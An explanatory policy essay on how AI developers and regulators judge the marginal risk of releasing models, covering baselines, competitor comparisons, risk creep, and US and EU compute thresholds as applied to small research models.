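Two companies can both report that a model adds little risk while measuring that risk against different baselines. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

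The three companies' current policies contain both kinds:

| Company | Baseline for judging whether a model is dangerous | How rivals' models count after that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023 (for new biological and chemical weapons) | They can help justify going ahead, with extra reporting and approval |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021 (for known biological and chemical weapons) | They can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |
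| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI (for all misuse) | They are one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

A company can reasonably use both baselines. The fixed one helps it find out whether its model could help someone do something terrible, and the moving one helps it estimate how much harm it would prevent by withholding the model. If it publishes only that estimate, readers may mistake "little added risk" for "little risk".

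Impact statements for small models nearly always use a post-AI baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a release appears to add risk. In the fake-news example above, the better version of the small model looked like a serious risk compared with writing by hand, but it saved nothing compared with using MiniCPM5.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after studying what people might do with them by tampering with the weights. Zhang summarises one test, which covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that could help someone make a biological weapon. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, open-weight models that anyone could already download, had comparable scores. The best models in the test came within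 five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Compared with what was available before AI, these results are alarming, because anyone with suitable hardware can now get troubleshooting advice of nearly expert quality from the model. But DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models already offered similar advice, so the release added little to what was available on this test.

The comparison with the two downloadable models matters more to a decision about publishing weights than the near-tie with a closed model that OpenAI can monitor. But comparable scores don't prove that a release adds nothing. According to Zhang, the study concluded that gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. The two findings are compatible because models with similar total scores can be good at different things, and even a slightly better model adds some capability. The test also measured only the models' knowledge,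 not whether anyone would have used DeepSeek or Kimi if OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private.

### Three conditions for misuse to stay level

Suppose a rival has released a model with weak safeguards, and a company relaxes the safeguards on its own equally capable model. Williams and colleagues list three further conditions that must hold for the total amount of misuse to stay the same.

Judging a model's risk by rivals' models assumes that people with bad intentions know about those models, which Williams and colleagues consider questionable. An attacker may use a famous model without realising that an obscure one would be more helpful. If the maker of the famous model relaxes its safeguards, the attacker gets help that they would not have looked for elsewhere.

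They also have to be able to switch to the rival's model with little effort. They probably can in most cases, but moving from a closed service to an open-weight model can require hardware and technical skill. Some of the influence operations described above stayed with Claude or ChatGPT even after bans or refusals.

Finally, using the two models together must bring no extra benefit, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely. They cite a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues, *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, as evidence that people can do more harm with several models together than with any one alone.

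In the formula for marginal risk, the first two conditions keep n_new close to zero, and the third keeps h_both from rising above h_old.

The conditions cover only misuse. Accidents differ because they depend on how many people use the unsafe models. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company relaxes its safeguards to match, more people receive bad advice, even though they could all have used the first chatbot.

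A company may not even be able to confirm that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed a danger threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It would know less about a rival's model, because public test results may be incomplete or flattering and the developer may keep some of its safeguards secret. A company that wants to save money on safeguards also has a reason to overestimate how dangerous a rival's model is and underestimate the rival's precautions.

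### Small increases that add up

Even a company that measures marginal risk perfectly can contribute to a large increase in total risk. Suppose that each company may release any model that raises the current risk by less than 5 percent, and that every new model raises it by 3 percent. Every release passes. If each company releases two models a year, the total at the end of the year, as a multiple of where it started, is:

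```
one company:      1.03^2    ≈  1.06
six companies:    1.03^12   ≈  1.43
```

With six companies, the risk has grown by 43 percent, though no company has broken the rule. If the companies had measured risk against its level at the start of the year, the second release would have exceeded the limit. A developer can also get a large advance past a 5 percent limit by splitting it into several releases.

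The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include all six companies in GovAI's list, calls this pattern "risk creep". It also describes the drawbacks of the obvious remedy, a fixed baseline. A developer that kept to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful rivals, and might not be able to keep to them for long without rules that bind everyone. A fixed baseline also does not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

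Reporting both figures would make the growth visible. Anthropic has promised to do this in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and to say so when it considers the absolute risk from a model significant even if its own share is small. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats the reports as a way for the company to signal that the industry's risk has become too high. Reporting does not stop the growth as a yearly limit for the whole industry would, but no single company can impose such a limit.

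### The least careful developer

If companies are allowed to relax their safeguards when a rival's are weaker, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues warn that one defector could set off a rapid decline, as others cut their safeguards to stay competitive.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer gives only limited protection against this. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of attempts at some misuse and the other developer's stopped 20 percent, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 21 percent and still keep that promise. Its other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should rule that out. But to apply that condition, OpenAI would have to know whether attackers are aware of the other developer's model, would switch to it, or would combine the two.

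Defenders of judging a model against its rivals can answer that regulators also judge new things by existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, the French initials for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The EU's code of practice for AI also appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect their own weights.

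GAMAB is a good precedent for judging a system by comparison with others, but not with the worst of them. It requires a rail company to match a good existing system, so standards cannot fall. Under the companies' clauses, only a rival's model with weak safeguards changes the decision, which means standards can fall but cannot rise. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

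The Frontier Model Forum suggests an approach closer to the transport rule, in which developers would commit to standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This would keep most companies from lowering their standards if the baseline is typical practice, but it would change nothing if the baseline is whatever the weakest developer does.

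Some of Anthropic's comparisons with competitors raise its own safety standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result. For models that could take over most AI research, it promises to delay development until it is as careful as its competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety, so the promise does not apply if even one cannot.

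A company can still choose to be more careful than its rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is some evidence against the idea that competition always forces standards down. It is too recent to show whether other companies will follow or how long Anthropic can continue the pause if they don't.

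### Whether "others do it" is an excuse

Some critics reject the comparison on moral grounds. They argue that people do not normally accept a risk to their lives just because someone else already imposes a similar one, and that a factory owner who poisons a river is not excused because another factory upstream does the same. The same objection applies to EleutherAI's claim that rich organisations would build large language models anyway.

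In a legal example from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so their marginal contribution was zero. Courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for an illness they all helped to cause.

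Simple arithmetic supports part of the objection. Suppose that two companies' models each have the same chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The second model then raises the total chance as follows:

```
1% each:     from  1%  to   1.99%
90% each:    from 90%  to  99%
```

When the chance that a model causes disaster is small, the second company adds almost as much risk as the first, so the first company's model does not excuse the second's. The second company adds only a tenth as much risk when the chance is large, because the world was already in extreme danger. A low marginal risk can therefore be a sign that the total risk is very high. If both models would fail for the same underlying reason, the second adds less risk than these figures suggest.

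Deliberate misuse often works differently, because one tool can replace another. A scammer who sends a hundred emails written with one model will not necessarily send a hundred more because a second model exists. If the scammer would have sent the same emails with the same success without the second model, withholding it protects nobody. Whether "others do it" is a fair excuse depends mostly on whether the new harm would replace harm that would have happened anyway or add to it.

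Scientists who work with dangerous viruses already make a distinction like this. If several laboratories hold a virus, the added risk from one more may be fairly low, while the risk from a new pathogen is more likely to be unacceptable. Williams and colleagues point out that these laboratories are strictly regulated and AI developers are not. Without such regulation, nobody checks a developer's claim that its model adds little risk.

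Another defence is proportionality, which doesn't depend on what others do. Google DeepMind writes that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, to balance safety with innovation. If a safeguard would prevent very little harm and would be very expensive or greatly hinder research, a developer can reasonably leave it out even if every rival has it. This defence is weak for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, since even a small chance of millions of deaths is a large expected harm, but it is much stronger for a model that writes incoherent news stories.

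### How far this applies to small research models

The accumulation objection loses most of its force when a model is well below the baseline. A post-AI baseline depends on the best model available for the misuse in question, so after a release it becomes:

```
new baseline = max(old baseline, ability of the new model)
```

A company near the frontier can raise this figure a little with each release, which makes the next release easier to justify. Releasing a 170-million-parameter model doesn't change the figure, even if a thousand researchers release similar ones, so it doesn't make later releases easier to justify.

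A small model can raise the baseline if the baseline is narrow, such as the best model that runs on an ordinary laptop or the best one in a language that large developers neglect. The next developer can then measure added risk from that higher level. The models that fit on a laptop have gone from GPT-2 to MiniCPM5 in this way. A developer who expects to lead such a category should compare the new model with those available at a fixed earlier date as well as with its closest competitor.

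Small-model researchers who argue that stronger models are already public also depend on the least careful developer. Their claim becomes true for any kind of misuse as soon as one company publishes the weights of a model that is good at it, however poor that company's judgement was. The researchers did not cause this problem, cannot reverse it by withholding a weaker model, and do little to make it worse. But a frontier company that uses the same argument to relax its safeguards makes it easier for the next company to do so.

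Researchers releasing a very weak model have less need to argue that others have already released stronger ones, because a very weak model can do little harm in absolute terms. They could follow Google DeepMind's order, first considering whether the model can do the harm at all and comparing it with rivals' models only if it can. If the model can't keep an expert's job consistent for two paragraphs, they could mostly answer the first question by printing a few samples, without comparing it to Claude or GPT.

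The three conditions still apply, because a model's rank doesn't indicate who knows of it or how they would use it. Awareness is rarely a problem for an obscure release, since anyone who finds the weights on Hugging Face is on a site that also offers many stronger models. Awareness could become a problem if a small model attracted as much publicity as GPT-2 did in 2019.

A person can easily switch to a stronger model if it runs on the same hardware. This is another reason for researchers to name a model that person could run, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

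The case that needs the most thought is a person pairing a strong closed model with a small downloaded one. A new release helps them only if it works better in that pairing than the free models they already have. For most purposes, a typical research model would work far less well than the altered versions of Llama 3 that CopyCop probably used. But a small model with an unusual skill could add risk even if its general ability is low. If it imitates a particular bank's emails better than any other downloadable model, the person can use it for the emails and the closed model for the rest of the work.

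Researchers have one advantage over the companies in these comparisons. OpenAI cannot inspect a closed rival's safeguards, but anyone can download Qwen and run it on the same task as a new model. Researchers can also assume that a determined person will remove an open-weight model's refusals, so they have no hidden safeguards to estimate. For the bank emails, they would ask several people to rate emails from both models, first with each model working alone and then with a stronger model planning the message.

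## How US and EU rules treat small and already matched models

Unlike a company, which can choose its own baseline, a government has to write one rule for thousands of developers. It can exempt a model because the model is small, measured by number of weights or training compute, or because people can already get something at least as capable. Small research models usually qualify on both grounds.

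### The American report on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, wrote it after receiving 332 public comments. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

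1. It is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them private.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the order to cover.
3. It comes from future models and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The third condition is close to the argument in the impact statements. NTIA's practical reason for it was that restrictions work best on models that are not out yet. It applied the condition mainly to policies that would restrict weights, and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. These positions are compatible because a ban that prevents very little harm can be a bad law even if releasing the model is a bad decision.

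The second condition exempts small models. The order covered models with "at least tens of billions" of weights, and NTIA left out those with fewer than 10 billion. This made small models part of the baseline, although some of the clearest harm in the report came from them. People used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million weights, to make images of child sexual abuse. NTIA acknowledged that the number of weights is a poor guide to ability. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights did better on several tests than the older Llama 2 with 70 billion.

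NTIA found that experts disagreed about whether open models posed a different disinformation risk from closed ones. People were already using open models to produce disinformation, and some researchers expected cheaper and larger campaigns. Others replied that campaigns depend on distribution, so producing the content was never the main obstacle. The influence operations that companies have since exposed mostly support the second view. NTIA also noted that little research existed on false information people get directly from chatbots, a gap that the persuasion experiments have partly filled.

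NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting when a risk passed its threshold. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Commenters quoted in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* put this gap at six to 18 months. The estimates for late 2026 given earlier are three to seven months. The methods differ, but the shorter estimates suggest that a government now has less time to respond.

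NTIA admitted that monitoring has a serious weakness for frontier models, because the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release. This matters much less for a small research model, since better models have usually been public for some time and any harm they make possible has had time to show.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its definition based on tens of billions of weights. The AI Action Plan his administration published that July encouraged developers to release open-weight models, in line with the earlier advice against restrictions.

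### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act is binding law with special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

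The EU AI Act gives no simple test for whether a model is "general-purpose", so the European Commission provided one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow for exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much computing its training took, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be general-purpose.

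The Act itself sets a second threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class if it judges the model's abilities or impact to be equivalent.

Above 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to document the model or appoint a representative. A developer must test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents only if the model is above 10^25 FLOP or the Commission decides that these duties apply.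 Open-source developers are not exempt from these additional duties.

The open-source exemption does not cover models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A developer who forbids commercial use to limit misuse therefore has more paperwork than one who sets no restrictions. This probably reduces safety only slightly, because people can easily ignore licences.

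### When research counts as research

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A laboratory can therefore train and study a model of any size without these duties applying, but publishing the weights may end the exemption. A developer places a model on the market by first supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, and offering a direct download can count.

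A start-up that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services is probably engaged in commercial activity under the EU AI Act. A university group that posts weights alongside a paper has a good argument that it is not. The Act also separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it is less clear how far that exemption covers weights that anyone can download for any purpose.

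These exemptions depend on what the developer is doing, and someone who later misuses the weights may have a very different purpose. They sensibly spare researchers paperwork, but they are not evidence that a research model is safe to release.

### Calculating the operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text:

```
operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × fragments of text used in training
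```

The 6 is an approximation. For each fragment of text, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A fragment used more than once in training counts each time.

Deschenaux and Gulcehre trained their 170-million-weight maths model for 250,000 steps, with 512 examples per step and 512 fragments in each. The OpenWebText model had a million steps and 1,024 fragments per example. The paper doesn't give the number of examples per step for that run, so the calculation assumes 512 again. GPT-J had about 6 billion weights and trained on about 400 billion fragments:

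```
maths model:         6 × 170 million × 66 billion    ≈  6.7 × 10^19
OpenWebText model:   6 × 170 million × 524 billion   ≈  5.3 × 10^20
GPT-J:               6 × 6 billion × 400 billion     ≈  1.4 × 10^22
```

The OpenWebText model is nearly 190 times below the general-purpose threshold. Its chip time provides a check that does not depend on the assumption about examples. The version that used the most took 1,587 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision used. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, they would have performed 5.7 × 10^21 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

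GPT-J is also below the threshold, at about a seventh of it, although people used it for an abusive forum bot and a chatbot for criminals. It would have been above the threshold that the Commission first considered. In the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the Commission's AI unit proposed 10^22:

| Model or threshold | Operations |
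|---|---|
| Deschenaux and Gulcehre's maths model | 6.7 × 10^19 |
| Deschenaux and Gulcehre's OpenWebText model | 5.3 × 10^20 |
| Threshold in the April 2025 draft | 10^22 |
| GPT-J | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| General-purpose threshold since July 2025 | 10^23 |
| Systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 |

The Commission explained the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of the examples behind the lower figure were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It did not claim that such models were hard to misuse.

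### What the threshold misses

The general-purpose threshold is meant to identify models that other companies are likely to build products on, so that those companies know what they are using. It is not meant to identify models that people might misuse, so GPT-J's position below it is not a failure of the rules. If GPT-J had been above it, EleutherAI would have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but neither would have stopped anyone from building WormGPT. Only the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations deal with misuse directly, and GPT-J would have needed about 700 times as much training to reach that level.

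A compute threshold is a poor measure of misuse risk. It doesn't account for training data, so it treats a model trained on bank emails the same as one trained on Sudoku puzzles if both used the same amount of compute. It also doesn't account for whether the developer published the weights, how many people will use the model, or whether a similar model is already available.

It also largely misses fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who alters a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the rules had covered GPT-J, the limit for altering it would have been:

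```
limit:                                    1.4 × 10^22 / 3              ≈  4.8 × 10^21
fine-tuning on 1 billion fragments:       6 × 6 billion × 1 billion    ≈  3.6 × 10^19
```

A billion fragments is several thousand books' worth of text, more than enough to give a model an abusive style, yet training on it uses less than 1 percent of the limit. The rule spares thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, but it does almost nothing to address the kind of adaptation that turned GPT-J into a tool for abuse.

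Better training methods cause a further problem because they let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. A model trained with just under 10^23 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number today. The Commission has said that it may change its approach as technology develops and could use test results in future.

### The case for keeping it

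The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can work out in a minute, before training starts, whether a model will cross it, whereas testing for misuse requires a model that already exists. When the AI Office proposed the draft threshold, it judged capability tests too immature to support reliable criteria, and it wanted a criterion that the many affected organisations could check easily. Requiring a full risk assessment just to find out whether the rules apply would be a heavy burden for a group of three researchers.

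Compute is also a better measure than the number of weights because it reflects the amount of training text. The Commission listed eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, which took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. All eight are smaller than GPT-J but took roughly 5 to 45 times as much compute to train. NTIA's limit of 10 billion weights would have exempted them all.

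NTIA accepted numerical thresholds as a first step for identifying models that deserve closer review, and recommended combining them with other factors, including training data, number of users and measured performance on particular tasks. That seems the right role for a threshold. Lowering it to 10^22 would have covered GPT-J, but also more academic models, and the duties it triggers would have done little to reduce misuse.

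A researcher can therefore cite the threshold to show that a model is probably outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Citing it in an impact statement as evidence of low misuse risk would be a mistake, since GPT-J would also fall below the threshold.

### Comparison with other models in the EU's rules

The AI Act also excuses some models from its systemic-risk class because they are less capable than the most advanced models. The class covers models whose abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the Commission does not treat as fixed. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, but must prove this with test results and cannot cite its own safeguards as a reason.

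A model that would have been in the class in 2025 might fall outside it in 2027 because rivals have overtaken it, even though it could do just as much harm. Leaving it out adds little risk if the rivals' weights are public, but if the better models are all closed and well monitored, an older open model could still be the most useful one for somebody with bad intentions. The Commission can still designate it in that case.

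The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the law. The code's chapter on systemic risk contains two comparisons with other models.

Developers can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk if they foresee no materially different way for it to cause that harm, it scores no higher on relevant tests, and they know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would make it riskier. They can then skip some of the work, such as independent testing for that risk. A template safety policy for developers by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on such models.

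A developer can use an existing model as the reference only if that model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared or has passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the model to make the comparison, and have no good reason to think its risk unacceptable. These conditions avoid the main problem with the companies' own clauses on competitors, which is that a reckless rival can lower the standard by releasing a dangerous model.

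The Code uses a different comparison for security. Developers normally have to protect their weights from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The impact statements apply the same reasoning to publication, but most are less precise than the Code, which requires a single existing model to be both stronger and freely available.

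The security exemption has weaknesses too. The downloadable model used for comparison can be one that its developer should never have released, and the word "capabilities" leaves open which abilities count.

Neither provision applies to small research models, which are far below the systemic-risk threshold, but researchers could still use both tests. Deschenaux and Gulcehre's models would easily pass the security test against Qwen2.5-1.5B. To pass the stricter test, the researchers would also have to judge Qwen's own misuse risk acceptable. The impact statements discussed earlier compare a new model with existing ones but don't address whether the existing models' risk is acceptable.
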